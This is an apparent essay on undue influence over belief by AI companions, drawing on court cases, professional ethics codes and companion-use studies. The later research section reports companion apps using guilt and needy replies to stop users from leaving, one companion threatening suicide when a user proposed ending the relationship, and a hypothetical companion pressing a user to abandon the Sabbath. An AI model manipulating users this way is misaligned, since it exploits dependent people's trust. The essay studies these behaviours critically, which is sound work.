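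On his twelfth day, somebody told him that the group belonged to the Unification Church. He was angry but stayed, and later gave the Church $6,000 and became a formal member. Deprogrammers hired by his parents seized him as he left the last session of California's bar examination. After three days with them, he gave up the Church. The other plaintiff, Tracy Leal, was a 19-year-old student whose recruiters did not tell her who they were for 22 days.

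The Church conceded, for the sake of argument, that its recruiters had lied, but argued that the lie no longer mattered because both recruits had learned the truth before joining. The recruits answered that by then the Church had made them incapable of refusing. The Supreme Court of California thought a jury should decide. It noted that experts disagreed about whether brainwashing existed, and did not choose between them.

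The judges distinguished *Katz* on two grounds. These plaintiffs were former members, so ruling for them would not subject any believer to deprogramming. They also accepted that their faith had been sincere, and complained only of how the Church had recruited them. The court said that the law protects religious belief absolutely but can regulate conduct, such as hiding a group's identity to bring people into a controlled environment. Unlike a novice who enters a monastery, these recruits did not know what they were submitting to. The court also revived Molko's claim that the Church had obtained his $6,000 by undue influence.

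Church Law & Tax's *Freedom of Religion* reports that under the ruling the plaintiffs could also sue for the deliberate infliction of emotional distress, but not over threats that God would punish them for leaving, because religious freedom protects such threats. The threat of eternal misery that had so worried Romilly was therefore protected in California, even though a false answer at a bus stop could lead to a trial.

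The court voted six to one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Church Can Be Sued on Recruiting*. The dissenting judge, Anderson, argued in *Leal v. Holy Spirit Ass'n for Unification of World Christianity* that the majority was imposing liability for religious persuasion. A supporter of the ruling, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Groups Debate Impact of ‘Moonie’ Court Ruling on Mainline Religions*, said it was about "informed consent". Her description fits the initial deception better than what followed. Once Molko knew who his hosts were, he could show that he had relied on the lie only by showing that the Church had disabled his judgement, so his case still depended on the disputed theory.

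The American Psychological Association attacked the theory of coercive persuasion in its *Molko* brief, calling it a negative value judgement "in scientific garb". It later withdrew the brief, but that did not settle the scientific question. Robbins, a sociologist writing during the controversy, thought "mind control" was a confused concept. He accepted that authoritarian sects committed abuses, but complained that deprogramming ignored the rights of committed devotees who called their own faith rational.

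The best-known evidence on whether the Unification Church could overpower its recruits comes from the sociologist Eileen Barker. In *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), she followed more than a thousand people who attended the Church's residential workshops in the London area in 1979. About nine in ten did not join, and most of those who did had left within two years, so the Church's methods were not irresistible.

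Her figures are weaker evidence about any one recruit. A method that fails with most people might still overwhelm a few who arrive lonely or unwell, and results from a London workshop may not hold for a Californian camp. In any case, undue influence does not require an irresistible technique, so Miss Skinner did not need to have the same power over everyone who visited her convent.

*Molko* would help Miriam only if someone had deceived her. She knows that her companion is an AI system and which company runs it. But if the provider had secretly designed it to discourage religious practices that reduce its use, she would have a grievance like Molko's, because she would have confided in a system whose purpose was hidden from her. She would have no such grievance if the remark was a by-product of how the model works.

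### Conversion by "undue influence" in India

Some Indian states apply the words "undue influence" to religious conversion. Odisha in 1967 and Madhya Pradesh in 1968 made it a crime to convert someone by force, fraud or material inducement, which the Madhya Pradesh law called "allurement". India's Supreme Court upheld both laws in *Rev. Stainislaus v State of Madhya Pradesh* (1977). It held that the constitutional right to propagate a religion covers explaining its tenets but not converting another person, because deliberately trying to convert someone interferes with their freedom of conscience. In *Kokkinakis*, the European judges treated the right to persuade as part of that freedom.

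Uttar Pradesh passed a stricter law in 2021. It prohibits conversion by misrepresentation, force, undue influence, coercion, allurement or fraud, and defines undue influence as the "unconscientious use" of power over another person to make them act as one wishes. Allurement includes gifts, jobs, free places at reputable religious schools, the prospect of a better lifestyle and "divine displeasure". Converts must notify a magistrate sixty days in advance, and the accused must prove that a conversion was lawful. Amendments in 2024 raised the maximum sentence to life imprisonment for some offences. The law does not count a return to one's immediately previous religion as conversion.

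Defenders of such laws argue that missionaries target poor and lower-caste people, and that someone who converts in return for schooling or medical care has not chosen freely. The European judges raised a similar objection to offering material advantages or pressing people in need. Critics reply that terms as broad as "allurement" can cover ordinary charity and preaching, and that advance notice exposes converts to pressure from relatives and neighbours. They also say that the police use the laws against Christian pastors and interfaith couples.

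The Uttar Pradesh law also puts the burden of proof on the accused without first requiring evidence of trust and a suspicious transaction, which is what justifies shifting the burden in English property law. The accused may also be imprisoned, whereas an English recipient would lose only the gift.

Indian courts have begun to limit these laws without overturning them. In 2021 the High Court of Gujarat suspended parts of the state's law as they applied to interfaith marriages without force, fraud or allurement. In September 2025 the Supreme Court asked several states to respond to requests to suspend their laws, and the next month it threw out a group of police cases alleging mass conversion in Uttar Pradesh. By the end of 2025 it had neither ruled on whether the newer laws were constitutional nor overruled *Stainislaus*.

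### The danger to religious freedom

A law that protects belief from improper influence requires officials to decide which influence is improper, and they may favour the religion they prefer. Greece's first constitution, in 1844, banned proselytism only when it was directed against the dominant religion. The 1975 constitution extended the ban to protect every known religion, but the ban posed little risk to the Orthodox majority. According to figures that Mr Kokkinakis supplied and the government did not dispute, police arrested 4,400 Jehovah's Witnesses between 1975 and 1992, and courts convicted 208. The officers in *Larissis* alleged that no Orthodox Christian had ever been convicted of the offence. *Greek opposition to evangelism* (Montgomery, 2011), written by the officers' lawyer, describes the law as a serious problem for every religious group outside the Orthodox Church. The Greek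 government later reported no further prosecutions in similar cases since the judgment.

Two judges in *Kokkinakis* thought the court should have condemned the Greek statute itself. Louis-Edmond Pettiti objected that it allowed the state to assess a person's weakness to punish whoever had persuaded her. He would have relied on ordinary laws against coercion, fraud and injury. Sibrand Karel Martens argued that a state bound to be neutral between religions has no standard for judging which attempts at conversion are proper. He thought adults should generally look after themselves, but allowed that this might not apply where the state has a particular duty of care.

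Nicolas Valticos, the Greek judge, dissented in the opposite direction. In *Larissis* he argued that any deliberate attempt to change someone's religion was improper if it went beyond an exchange of views, and warned that brainwashing might work "by flooding or drop by drop". "Drop by drop" describes how a companion could influence someone over months of friendly conversation. But his rule would also forbid Miriam's sister from arguing, week after week, that Miriam should give up the Sabbath, even though Miriam might want to hear those arguments.

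The safer course is to regulate how someone exerts influence, as the Californian court tried to do, and leave the content of the belief alone. A rule against concealing a system's purpose, or against raising a subject again after the user has asked the system to stop, does not require anyone to decide whether the Sabbath is worth keeping. It should apply equally whether a companion urges an atheist to start praying or presses Miriam to keep the Sabbath after she has decided to stop. Uttar Pradesh's exemption for returning converts shows how a law presented as protecting free choice can favour the religion a person started with. A filter that blocked only criticism of religious practice would also favour the religion Miriam started with, including on the evening when she wanted help deciding whether to leave.

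## How do therapists, doctors and teachers treat the beliefs of people who depend on them?

A professional body can discipline a member for how she spoke to a patient about religion, even if the patient lost no money and never changed his mind. Professional rules therefore cover conduct that the law of undue influence mostly does not. The professions discussed here all allow some conversation about belief, but they differ on who may raise the subject, for what purpose, and how far a professional may go in giving her own opinion.

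### Counsellors and psychiatrists

The American Counseling Association's *ACA Code of Ethics* (2014) describes trust as "the cornerstone of the counseling relationship". Under Section A.4.b, counsellors should be aware of their own values, avoid imposing them on clients, and seek training where they risk doing so, especially if their values conflict with the client's goals. Counsellors may still hold firm views and ask clients about theirs. The rule against imposing values protects clients who have confided in a counsellor and expect her to work towards their goals.

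The ASACB counselling code (2022) gives a fuller reason. Just before its rule on values, it describes the intimacy and "power differential" in counselling and states that counsellors should not meet their personal needs at a client's expense. For example, a counsellor who is lonely at weekends should not encourage a client to keep Saturdays free for extra sessions. Miriam's provider has a similar interest in her giving up the Sabbath.

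Counsellors have disagreed about what to do when they cannot set their values aside. *Values in the Counseling Profession* discusses *Ward v. Wilbanks* (2009), which arose after a university expelled a trainee who had refused on religious grounds to counsel a gay client and had asked for someone else to see him. In 2012 a federal appeals court sent her claim back for a jury to consider, partly because the ethical rules of the time did not clearly forbid such referrals. The American Counseling Association's 2014 code does forbid referrals based solely on the counsellor's own values. A client who has just explained his problem may take a referral, however polite, as a judgement on him.

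The 2014 wording may soon change. NBCC's *Understanding the Upcoming Changes to the ACA Code of Ethics* (2026) describes a comprehensive revision, with a draft open for public comment until 24 April. Four days before the deadline, PCA complained in *Provide your Feedback on the New Ethics Code by 4/24!* (2026) that only 80 people had engaged with the draft as of the association's conference.

The American Psychiatric Association (not the psychologists' association that filed a brief in *Molko*) gives psychiatrists similar guidance. Its *Resource Document on Religious/Spiritual Commitments and Psychiatric Practice* (2006) tells them to respect patients' values, beliefs and worldviews. They may ask about these commitments, and even offer interpretations of them, but with empathy. They should handle any conflict with concern for "the patient's vulnerability to the attitudes of the psychiatrist".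 That vulnerability closely matches one part of emotional dependence, the fear of losing someone's approval. A patient who dreads her psychiatrist's disapproval may drop a belief in response to a raised eyebrow.

The association has long told its members not to impose antireligious views either, so the rule protects believers as well as atheists. *Religion, Spirituality, and Ethics in Psychiatric Practice* treats other questions as still difficult, including whether psychiatrists may practise from a particular religious viewpoint or join in religious practices with patients. A patient who chose a psychiatrist because they share a faith might welcome both, but may also find it harder to tell the psychiatrist about new doubts.

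### Doctors, teachers and chaplains

*Personal beliefs and medical practice*, guidance from the General Medical Council (GMC), which sets professional standards for doctors in the United Kingdom, was in force in June 2026. It lets a doctor ask about a patient's beliefs when they bear on his care, but she must not press him to discuss or justify them. She may talk about her own beliefs only if he asks directly or indicates that he would welcome it, and even then she must not impose them. The GMC's general standards also forbid her to express her beliefs to patients in ways that "exploit their vulnerability" or could reasonably cause them distress.

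Doctors can still disagree with patients about medicine. Suppose a Jehovah's Witness refuses a blood transfusion before an operation. His surgeon can tell him that, in her clinical opinion, he may die without one. She must not pressure him to accept it, and she should avoid sounding as though she is judging his religion. He has good reason to trust her about blood loss, but she has no training in what God permits. He also needs her to operate, which makes it awkward for him to argue with her.

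The GMC proposed new wording in its *Public consultation on Personal beliefs and medical practice guidance* (2026), which ran from 19 March to 11 June. In the passage on doctors' own beliefs, the *Revised Personal beliefs and medical practice guidance draft for consultation* (2026) no longer mentions patients who indicate that they would welcome a discussion of those beliefs. It tells doctors to focus on the patient's care and to be careful about the professional boundary if a patient asks about the doctor's beliefs.

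The difference would matter when it is unclear whether someone has invited an opinion. Miriam had grumbled about her Saturdays for weeks, and a well-meaning listener might have guessed that she wanted an opinion on the Sabbath. The current guidance leaves a doctor some room to make that kind of guess, though the draft leaves less.

The *Teachers' Standards* (2011), which have applied in England since September 2012, forbid teachers to express personal beliefs "in ways which exploit pupils' vulnerability" or might lead pupils to break the law. A teacher can presumably still answer a pupil who asks whether she believes in God. But she would probably break the rule if she kept a grieving twelve-year-old after class to tell him that his grandmother was not in heaven.

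Pupils are young, and the law requires most of them to be educated, in school or elsewhere. The teacher who tells them her beliefs also marks their work. The Teaching Council of Aotearoa New Zealand's *Managing beliefs* likewise links its guidance on teachers' beliefs to teachers' significant influence over learners' futures. These reasons apply only weakly to Miriam, an adult who can close the app. They apply more to the Texas teenager whose mother testified to the Senate, although nobody required him to use Character.AI.

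Because religion is their job, hospital chaplains may pray with a patient, read scripture to him and talk about death in the language of his faith. A surgeon who started any of this uninvited would get into trouble. Even so, the Common Code of Ethics that several North American chaplaincy and pastoral-care bodies adopted in 2004 tells members not to impose their own values and beliefs on the people they serve, and to be mindful of the imbalance of power and not exploit it. That imbalance exists partly because a patient in a hospital bed cannot easily leave and may be frightened.

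The chaplain is free to discuss what the patient has agreed to discuss. A man who asks for a chaplain has invited a religious conversation and has some idea of what he will hear. But a Catholic who asks for communion has not agreed to be argued into another church. If chaplains accept this limit, advertising a companion as suitable for spiritual conversation would not be enough to remove the objection to the message about the Sabbath.

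### A nurse and her patients

Sarah Kuteh, a nurse at Dartford and Gravesham NHS Trust, assessed patients before surgery. UK Human Rights Blog's *Proselytising nurse’s dismissal upheld by the Court of Appeal* (2019) explains that her assessment form required a simple question about each patient's religion, but no further discussion.

In March and April 2016, patients complained that she had gone further. Law & Religion UK's *Article 9 ECHR & promotion of religious views by employees* reports that she had asked one woman what she thought Easter was about, and a man what he thought being a Christian meant. A man about to have major surgery for bowel cancer said she had told him he would have a better chance of survival if he prayed.

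The matron warned Ms Kuteh orally and in writing, and Ms Kuteh promised not to discuss religion unless a patient raised it. More complaints followed, including one from a cancer patient who had answered "open minded" when she asked about his religion. According to Personnel Today, he compared the encounter to a Monty Python sketch and alleged that she gripped his hand tightly, said an intense prayer and asked him to sing Psalm 23.

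*Conversations about religion with patients*, by Gettins, Rowley and Prosser, reports that the trust dismissed the nurse after upholding three allegations: she had disobeyed a reasonable instruction, held unwanted discussions about religion, and broken the nurses' code. Paragraph 20.7 of the code tells nurses not to express their personal beliefs "in an inappropriate way". Her lawyers argued that the trust should have distinguished appropriate from inappropriate expressions of faith and recognised that she was genuinely trying to comfort patients.

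In *Kuteh v Dartford and Gravesham NHS Trust* (2019), the Court of Appeal unanimously rejected Kuteh's appeal. Lord Justice Singh said that the trust had objected to her starting religious discussions and disobeying an instruction to stop, and had not imposed a blanket ban on religious speech. Christianity Today reports that she later returned to nursing after a year of restrictions.

The court decided only that a reasonable employer could have dismissed her. Because she had broken a promise after a formal warning, the case is little help in deciding what should follow a single unprompted remark like the one Miriam received. The court also didn't define improper proselytism, which the European judges had also declined to do in *Kokkinakis*.

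The facts still show why patients are easy to pressure. They had to complete the assessment before their operations, so walking out might have seemed risky. The remark about survival was worse than an ordinary religious opinion because a nurse had linked a religious act to a medical benefit, and a frightened man might take that as clinical advice. The patient who said he was "open minded" was answering a question on a form, but the nurse appears to have treated his answer as permission to pray over him.

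In an opinion by Judge Callahan, a federal appeals court upheld a California county's rule that stopped one of its social services employees from discussing religion with his clients.

### A manager and her junior

In *Wasteney v East London NHS Foundation Trust*, the complaint came from a colleague of Victoria Wasteney, the head of forensic occupational therapy at a secure mental health facility. The colleague, whom the judgment calls EN, was a newly qualified occupational therapist in her first placement and apparently on her first long stay away from home. Wasteney was a born-again Christian, and EN was a Muslim of Pakistani heritage.

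The Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Wasteney v East London NHS Foundation Trust* (2016) sets out EN's account of how her manager, Miss Wasteney, treated her. Miss Wasteney repeatedly invited her to church events, and EN always said she was busy. When EN mentioned her Crohn's disease, Miss Wasteney said there was no such illness because the Bible never mentions it, and that only Jesus could cure her. She gave EN a book about a Muslim woman who converts to Christianity. After EN had surgery, Miss Wasteney put a hand on her knee and prayed over her for about ten minutes in her office. EN went to the toilet to hide her distress, and Miss Wasteney followed to ask whether she was all right.

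Miss Wasteney said that the conversations were consensual and had grown out of EN's own interest. Some of EN's text messages were friendly, but someone who needs her manager's goodwill has a reason to be friendly even when she is declining. The tribunal noted that the messages were also consistent with EN finding excuses not to go.

The trust upheld three of eight allegations: the book, the prayer with the laying on of hands, and the invitations. It rejected a complaint about a DVD on human trafficking because both women cared about that subject. The disciplinary panel thought staff might find it hard to refuse invitations from someone so senior. It gave Miss Wasteney a final written warning, which an internal appeal reduced to a first written warning.

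She sued for discrimination and harassment, and lost. The employment tribunal was sure she believed she was acting in EN's interests. But it thought the trust had disciplined her for putting improper pressure on a junior employee, and would have done much the same if she had pressed a political view. Judge Eady upheld that decision in 2016. The reasoning resembles what the European Court of Human Rights said about rank in *Larissis*, though the penalty here was a warning from an employer rather than a criminal conviction. In its 2026 draft, the GMC also tells doctors not to impose their beliefs on colleagues.

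Miss Wasteney's barrister warned against letting tribunals decide who is too vulnerable to hear about someone else's religion. Judge Eady replied that the tribunal had not done this, because EN had complained herself. That reply addresses Judge van Dijk's worry in *Larissis*, where the Greek courts overrode a convert's own evidence that he had acted freely. A rule that begins with the listener's complaint treats her as the authority on what she wanted, but the people who depend most on a relationship may never complain, as the parishioner in *Quek* never did.

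Friendly replies are also weak evidence that a companion's user welcomes a subject. Suppose Miriam had answered the message about the Sabbath with "Ha, maybe you're right!" and gone back to the recipe. She might have agreed, or she might have wanted to keep the evening pleasant. At her disciplinary hearing, Miss Wasteney said she had not felt she was in her senior role when she prayed over EN, but EN still had to work for her.

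### Do clients take on their therapists' values?

The rules against imposing values matter more if therapists' values affect their clients. In an early test of this, published in 1955, David Rosenthal asked twelve patients and their therapists about their moral values on sex, aggression and authority, testing the patients before and after treatment. Patients who improved tended to move towards their therapists' values, while those who didn't improve tended to move away.

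With only twelve patients, one or two unusual people could have produced much of this pattern. The study also had no untreated group to show how much people's answers change without therapy. Even if the pattern is real, several explanations fit it. The therapists may have persuaded their patients. Patients who were already recovering may have grown calmer about sex and authority, and so come to resemble therapists who were calm about both. Or the people judging improvement may have taken answers closer to the therapists' as a sign of health.

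A patient's scores can also move towards his therapist's even if the therapist hasn't influenced his beliefs. Suppose that a patient in crisis scores 9 out of 10 for hostility to authority, and his therapist scores 5. A month later the patient is less upset and scores 7, although the two of them may never have discussed authority. People who start with extreme scores usually move towards the middle, and therapists' scores may well be there already.

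In 1992 Kelly and Strupp studied about three dozen patients and their therapists using the Rokeach Value Survey, which asks people to rank values such as freedom, family security and salvation. The patients who improved most had values moderately similar to their therapists', which suggests that a close match isn't necessary and might not help. Religious values seemed likely to matter in pairing patients with therapists.

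Their sample was still small, and in a ranking, one value can rise only if another falls. Someone who comes to value freedom more may therefore rank salvation lower while believing in it as firmly as before. The ranking also doesn't measure whether she still goes to church.

Reviews of this research found that clients' values often move towards their therapists' during treatment. Kelly's 1990 review noted that therapists tended to rate the clients who converged with them as more improved, but independent measures gave much less support for a link between convergence and improvement. A therapist may find it easier to see progress in someone who has come to share her views. Beutler and Bergan's 1991 review also linked convergence with successful therapy, and reported more movement where clients and therapists began further apart, though those pairs also had the most room to converge by chance.

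None of these studies randomly assigned people to therapists with different values and compared them with people who had no therapist. They therefore do not show how much influence therapists have, or whether clients who depend on their therapists change more. They do make the worry behind the codes reasonable. The codes can be justified without stronger evidence, because a professional body does not have to show that a therapist would succeed in pressing her religion on a client before forbidding her to try.

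### When may a therapist challenge a belief?

Many clients need a therapist who will question their beliefs. A man who believes that one mistake at work makes him worthless needs help questioning that belief. Some harmful beliefs are moral or religious, such as a woman's conviction that God wants her to stay with a husband who beats her. If her therapist says nothing out of respect for her values, she might take the silence as agreement.

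In a 1986 article, Alan Tjeltveit discussed what he called value conversion, in which clients take on their therapists' values. He distinguished values that concern mental health from moral, religious and political ones. Therapists are trained to deal with mental health values, and clients come to them partly to change those values. Influence over religion or politics is harder to justify because it may restrict clients' freedom, goes beyond what they agreed to, and is usually outside the therapist's competence.

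The distinction works well at the extremes. Helping the man stop thinking he is worthless is ordinary therapy, and persuading him to change his vote isn't. It works less well when a religious practice is hard to separate from a mental disorder. Suppose a devout client is late for work because he repeats a prayer forty times every morning, fearing that he has mispronounced a word. His therapist may ask him to say it once and put up with the anxiety. She is asking him to change how he prays, but for a clinical purpose he shares. She could suggest that he ask his clergyman whether once is enough, so that he gets advice from someone outside the relationship.

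Consent helps most when it comes early. At a first session, a therapist can explain that she may question beliefs that seem to keep a client anxious, and that he can tell her to leave a subject alone. He can still easily find another therapist. After a year of weekly sessions, he may agree to almost anything she suggests because he doesn't want to lose her. Miriam might agree for the same reason if her companion asked on that Thursday, after months of conversation, whether it could give a blunt opinion.

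A therapist can also disclose her own values so that the client can allow for them. She might say, "I'm not religious, so you may want to keep that in mind when you weigh my view of this." This might help him resist her influence, but it might also increase it if he admires her and wants to be like her. The GMC's caution about doctors' beliefs therefore conflicts with the case for disclosure. A brief disclosure is easiest to defend when the therapist's values are affecting her advice, or when the client asks.

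These conditions help to distinguish exploring a client's values from imposing the therapist's own. A therapist explores a client's values by helping him work out what he believes and what follows from it. If Miriam told a therapist that her Saturdays were lonely, the therapist might ask what the day used to be like, what she would miss if she gave it up, and whether there was anyone she could invite to lunch. Miriam might decide to stop keeping the Sabbath, or she might ask her sister round. The therapist would be imposing her own values if she treated one of these choices as the right one and kept returning to the subject until Miriam made it.

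A therapist can impose her opinion through questions as effectively as through statements. If she asked ten gentle questions about the burdens of the Sabbath and none about its pleasures, her opinion would be obvious. One check on whether she is exploring Miriam's beliefs is how she responds to an answer she did not hope for. If Miriam said the Sabbath had got her through the divorce, a therapist who was exploring would want to hear more. The companion's message was an imposition because it recommended an answer without asking Miriam anything, on a subject she had not raised that evening.

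Miriam's sister could have sent the same message without breaking any rule. She never agreed to a professional role, and she would be tiring to talk to if she checked for consent and clinical purpose before giving an opinion. An AI companion usually has no clinical purpose either, so there is no agreed goal for judging whether a challenge is relevant. But like a therapist, it listens to private troubles for an hour at a time and doesn't need her help in return, and a company profits from the conversation. How much of a therapist's restraint a companion should show therefore depends partly on how heavily its users rely on it. If most of them treat it as one friend among many, the full set of professional rules would be too strict.

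## How emotionally dependent do users of AI companions become?

A companion's makers have more reason to copy a therapist's restraint if many of its users depend on it heavily. A dependent user fears losing the companion or its approval. Researchers have mostly studied the loss of the companion itself, and the best experiments on this come from Kirk and colleagues, whose main trial began with a survey of companionship use.

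### How the UK trials worked

Between April and June 2025, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to an AI system for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 joined a separate trial with a single session and a follow-up about a month later. Everyone talked to a version of Llama-3.1-70B, a model that Meta lets others download and modify.

To give some participants a warm, relationship-seeking AI and others a cold one, the researchers altered the model's internal calculations. They didn't rely on written instructions because users can often get a model to ignore them. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, which pass through a series of layers before the model produces each word. The researchers trained a "steering vector", another list of numbers, on thousands of examples that paired a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. Adding the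 vector at one layer makes relationship-seeking replies more likely, and subtracting it makes relationship-avoiding replies more likely.

The steered model replaces the numbers at that layer, *A*, with *A* + *λv*, where *v* is the vector. The researchers set *λ* to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 to make five versions of the model. At 1, the model joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and acted as though it had a stake in the user's life. At −1, it was formal and impersonal. In simulated conversations, requests such as "act more like a tool" barely changed the steered model, whereas models that relied on written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale.

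The researchers randomly assigned each participant a version of the AI and a topic, either personal matters or UK policy. They also randomized whether the AI could remember earlier conversations.

### What changed in a month

The table compares people who used the two relationship-seeking versions with people who used the two relationship-avoiding ones. Participants answered on scales from 0 to 100.

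| What participants rated | Average difference with relationship-seeking AI |
|---|---|
| Separation distress: sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.04 points |
| Perceived understanding: feeling connected to the AI and understood by it | +10.34 |
| Reliance: wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions, or using its advice and information | +2.71 |
| Self-disclosure: comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.47 |
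| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | +14.48 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.83 |

Participants were randomly assigned to the versions, so the model's manner very probably caused these differences. Most of them are small. A participant who would have rated her sadness at 40 with a cold model would have rated it at about 46 with a warm one. Even with the largest effect, the average participant still saw the AI as more of a tool than a friend.

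Attachment peaked at a warmth setting of 0.5 and fell again at 1, where the model's displays of feeling seem to have put people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025, and the typical 2025 model behaved like theirs at a setting of about 0.27. General-purpose assistants were therefore already on the warm side, and not far from the setting that produced the most attachment.

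Whether the AI remembered participants made surprisingly little difference, although they could easily tell. Even people whose AI had no memory found relationship-seeking versions more personalised. If the same holds outside the trial, Miriam's attachment may come more from how her companion talks than from what it knows about her divorce.

Flattery may also be part of the cause. Steering the model from cold to warm, over a slightly wider range of settings than the trial used, raised its score on a sycophancy test from 37% to 89%. Some participants may have grown attached to the AI's warmth and others to its agreement with them, but the trial cannot separate the two effects.

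### Wanting it more and liking it less

After the first session, participants rated relationship-seeking AI 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding AI, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Separation distress rose by about two points a week in every group, and slightly faster with the warmer versions. Addiction researchers distinguish liking something from wanting it, and Kirk and colleagues think the two were diverging.

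Most of the rise in distress came in the final week, when participants were about to lose both the AI and a paid daily task that 93% of them said they had enjoyed. Some of the sadness may therefore have been about the study ending. That would not explain the gap between the warm and cold versions, since everyone earned the same hourly rate.

The researchers classed 23.0% of participants as showing signs of dependency because their distress rose over the month while their liking fell. This label depends only on the direction of the changes, so someone whose sadness rose from 10 to 14 while her liking fell from 80 to 78 would get the same label as someone who was distraught. Relationship-seeking AIs led to about one more case for every 23 people than relationship-avoiding ones did, so warmth did not cause most of the cases. When people had personal conversations with a warm AI, as in most companionship,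 there was one more case for every 11 people than when they discussed policy with a cold AI.

At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down, and let them either say goodbye to their AI or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took time and earned them nothing, but 44% did it. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as in the single-session trial. Some people were probably just being polite, but those who said goodbye also reported much more separation distress than those who didn't (65.6 against 35.9).

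Relationship-seeking AI improved people's mood slightly more after each conversation, but this effect shrank over the month, and the AI had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed policy. A comparison with the single-session trial suggests that this difference arose because the policy debates helped somewhat, not because the personal conversations did harm, although participants were not randomly assigned to the two trials.

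These results show that a warm manner can produce mild attachment in ordinary adults within a month, at ten minutes a day. The study did not test what happens after a year of hour-long conversations that users choose to have, and it leaves open whether attachment changes anyone's convictions. The team measured support for policies before and after each political conversation, and set weekly tasks on moral dilemmas and charitable giving. However, the main paper does not report an effect on political attitudes, and it leaves the moral and charitable tasks to a separate paper.

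### Heavier use

Another four-week trial let people use a chatbot more freely. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on 981 people who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers, from MIT and OpenAI, randomly assigned participants to type or speak to the chatbot, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

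The clearest pattern was that participants who chose to use the chatbot more each day tended to end the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, whichever version they had. Heavy use may have caused this, but lonely people may also have talked to the chatbot more. Participants who trusted the chatbot more also tended to be more dependent on it. That matters for the comparison with undue influence, since a claimant who relied on someone usually trusted them too.

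### When the user says goodbye

Most companion apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, so their providers gain when users stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular apps respond when a user tries to leave. In 1,200 conversations, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye.

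In 43% of cases, the companion answered the user's farewell with one of six manipulative tactics. Some replies tried to make the user feel guilty ("You're leaving already?"). Others offered to share a secret or a selfie, or were written as though the user could not leave. The apps would have many chances to use these tactics on real users. Between 11% and 23% of real conversations with three chatbots, one of which was among the six apps, included a farewell, and the share exceeded half in some of the longest conversations.

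The team then tried the tactics on 3,300 American adults in controlled chats. The most effective one produced up to 14 times as much engagement after the goodbye as an ordinary reply, partly because people normally do very little after saying goodbye. Curiosity and anger explained the effect, not enjoyment. An angry reply such as "I said I'm going!" counts as engagement but is hardly a sign of dependence. The tactics also made people more likely to say they would give up the app, especially when the companion sounded needy or coercive.

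People in these experiments had no history with the chatbot, so staying a few minutes longer is poor evidence of a bond. An attached user might respond differently, particularly to guilt. When a participant in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* suggested ending the relationship, her companion threatened suicide. A user who stays after that may be doing so for the companion's sake instead of their own. Knowing that the companion is software may not make leaving easier. In the Reddit posts studied in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, users who knew this still described guilt, obligation and grief.

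The UK trials suggest that some users also become less sure that the AI is only software. After a month, participants who used relationship-seeking AI rated the chance that AI systems are really conscious about five points higher than those who used colder versions, though most participants still thought AI systems were not conscious. A single session had no such effect a month later.

### People who already have companions

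Interviews and chat histories show much stronger bonds than the trials do, but mostly because of how researchers found the participants. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. It recruited them through advertisements on Reddit, Discord and the Chinese platform RedNote, and by writing to people who had posted publicly about their relationships. Thirteen of the 16 also shared parts of their chats. This method is useful for learning what companions do in intense relationships, but it can't show how many users have one.

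The teenage study has the same limit on a larger scale. Its researchers collected 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities, searched them for words about attachment, distress and overuse, and used a language model to estimate which posters were aged 13 to 17. The remaining 3,930 posts include many accounts of lost sleep and neglected schoolwork, but the researchers had searched for such problems, and teenagers who chat to a companion briefly and forget about it are unlikely to post.

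*From Reliance to Overreliance* examines conversations closer to ordinary use. Researchers had surveyed 303 adults who used Replika or Character.AI, and 167 agreed to donate their chats. After removing fragments and pure role-play, the researchers studied 114 conversations from 110 people. They looked for signs that users relied too much on the companion, such as repeatedly seeking comfort or trusting its judgement over their own, and separately for signs of harm to users or their relationships.

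At least one sign of overreliance appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, but in only 9.8% of users' messages. Signs of harm appeared in 10.5% of the conversations, or about 12. Reading the 63.2% as the share of people who were dependent would greatly overstate dependence, because one sign was enough to count a conversation and the researchers stress that these signs do not establish harm. The 10.5% might understate the harm. Nearly half of those surveyed kept their chats private, perhaps because those chats were the most intimate, and people do not always tell a companion how it is harming them.

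Many of the histories were also short. Among the 63 people whose chats had usable dates, half had histories of about two and a half hours or less, while others had histories of several months. An average over such a group is a poor guide to the long-term users who are most likely to be dependent.

*How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) apparently started from the same survey. The researchers asked 110 companion users to talk once a week to a chatbot with no designed personality. At first the participants saw it quite differently from their own companions, but from the third week their impressions of the two began to converge. People who already have a companion may come to relate to a new chatbot in the same way. In that case, Miriam might soon stop seeing her spreadsheet assistant as just a tool if she began chatting to it. However, the study had no comparison group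 of people without companions, who might also warm to a chatbot after three conversations.

### Is it attachment?

Psychologists use "attachment" for a particular kind of bond, first studied between children and their carers. According to HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*, De Freitas argued in a May 2026 paper that bonds with AI companions show all four of the usual markers of attachment. People try to stay close to an attachment figure, are distressed when they lose it, turn to it for comfort, and draw enough security from it to cope with the rest of life. He points to a study of 14 Replika users who had worked their companions into lunch breaks and bedtimes. In another study, Replika users rated themselves closer to their companions than to anyone in their lives except a family member, whereas users of a general-purpose assistant ranked it below the people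 they knew.

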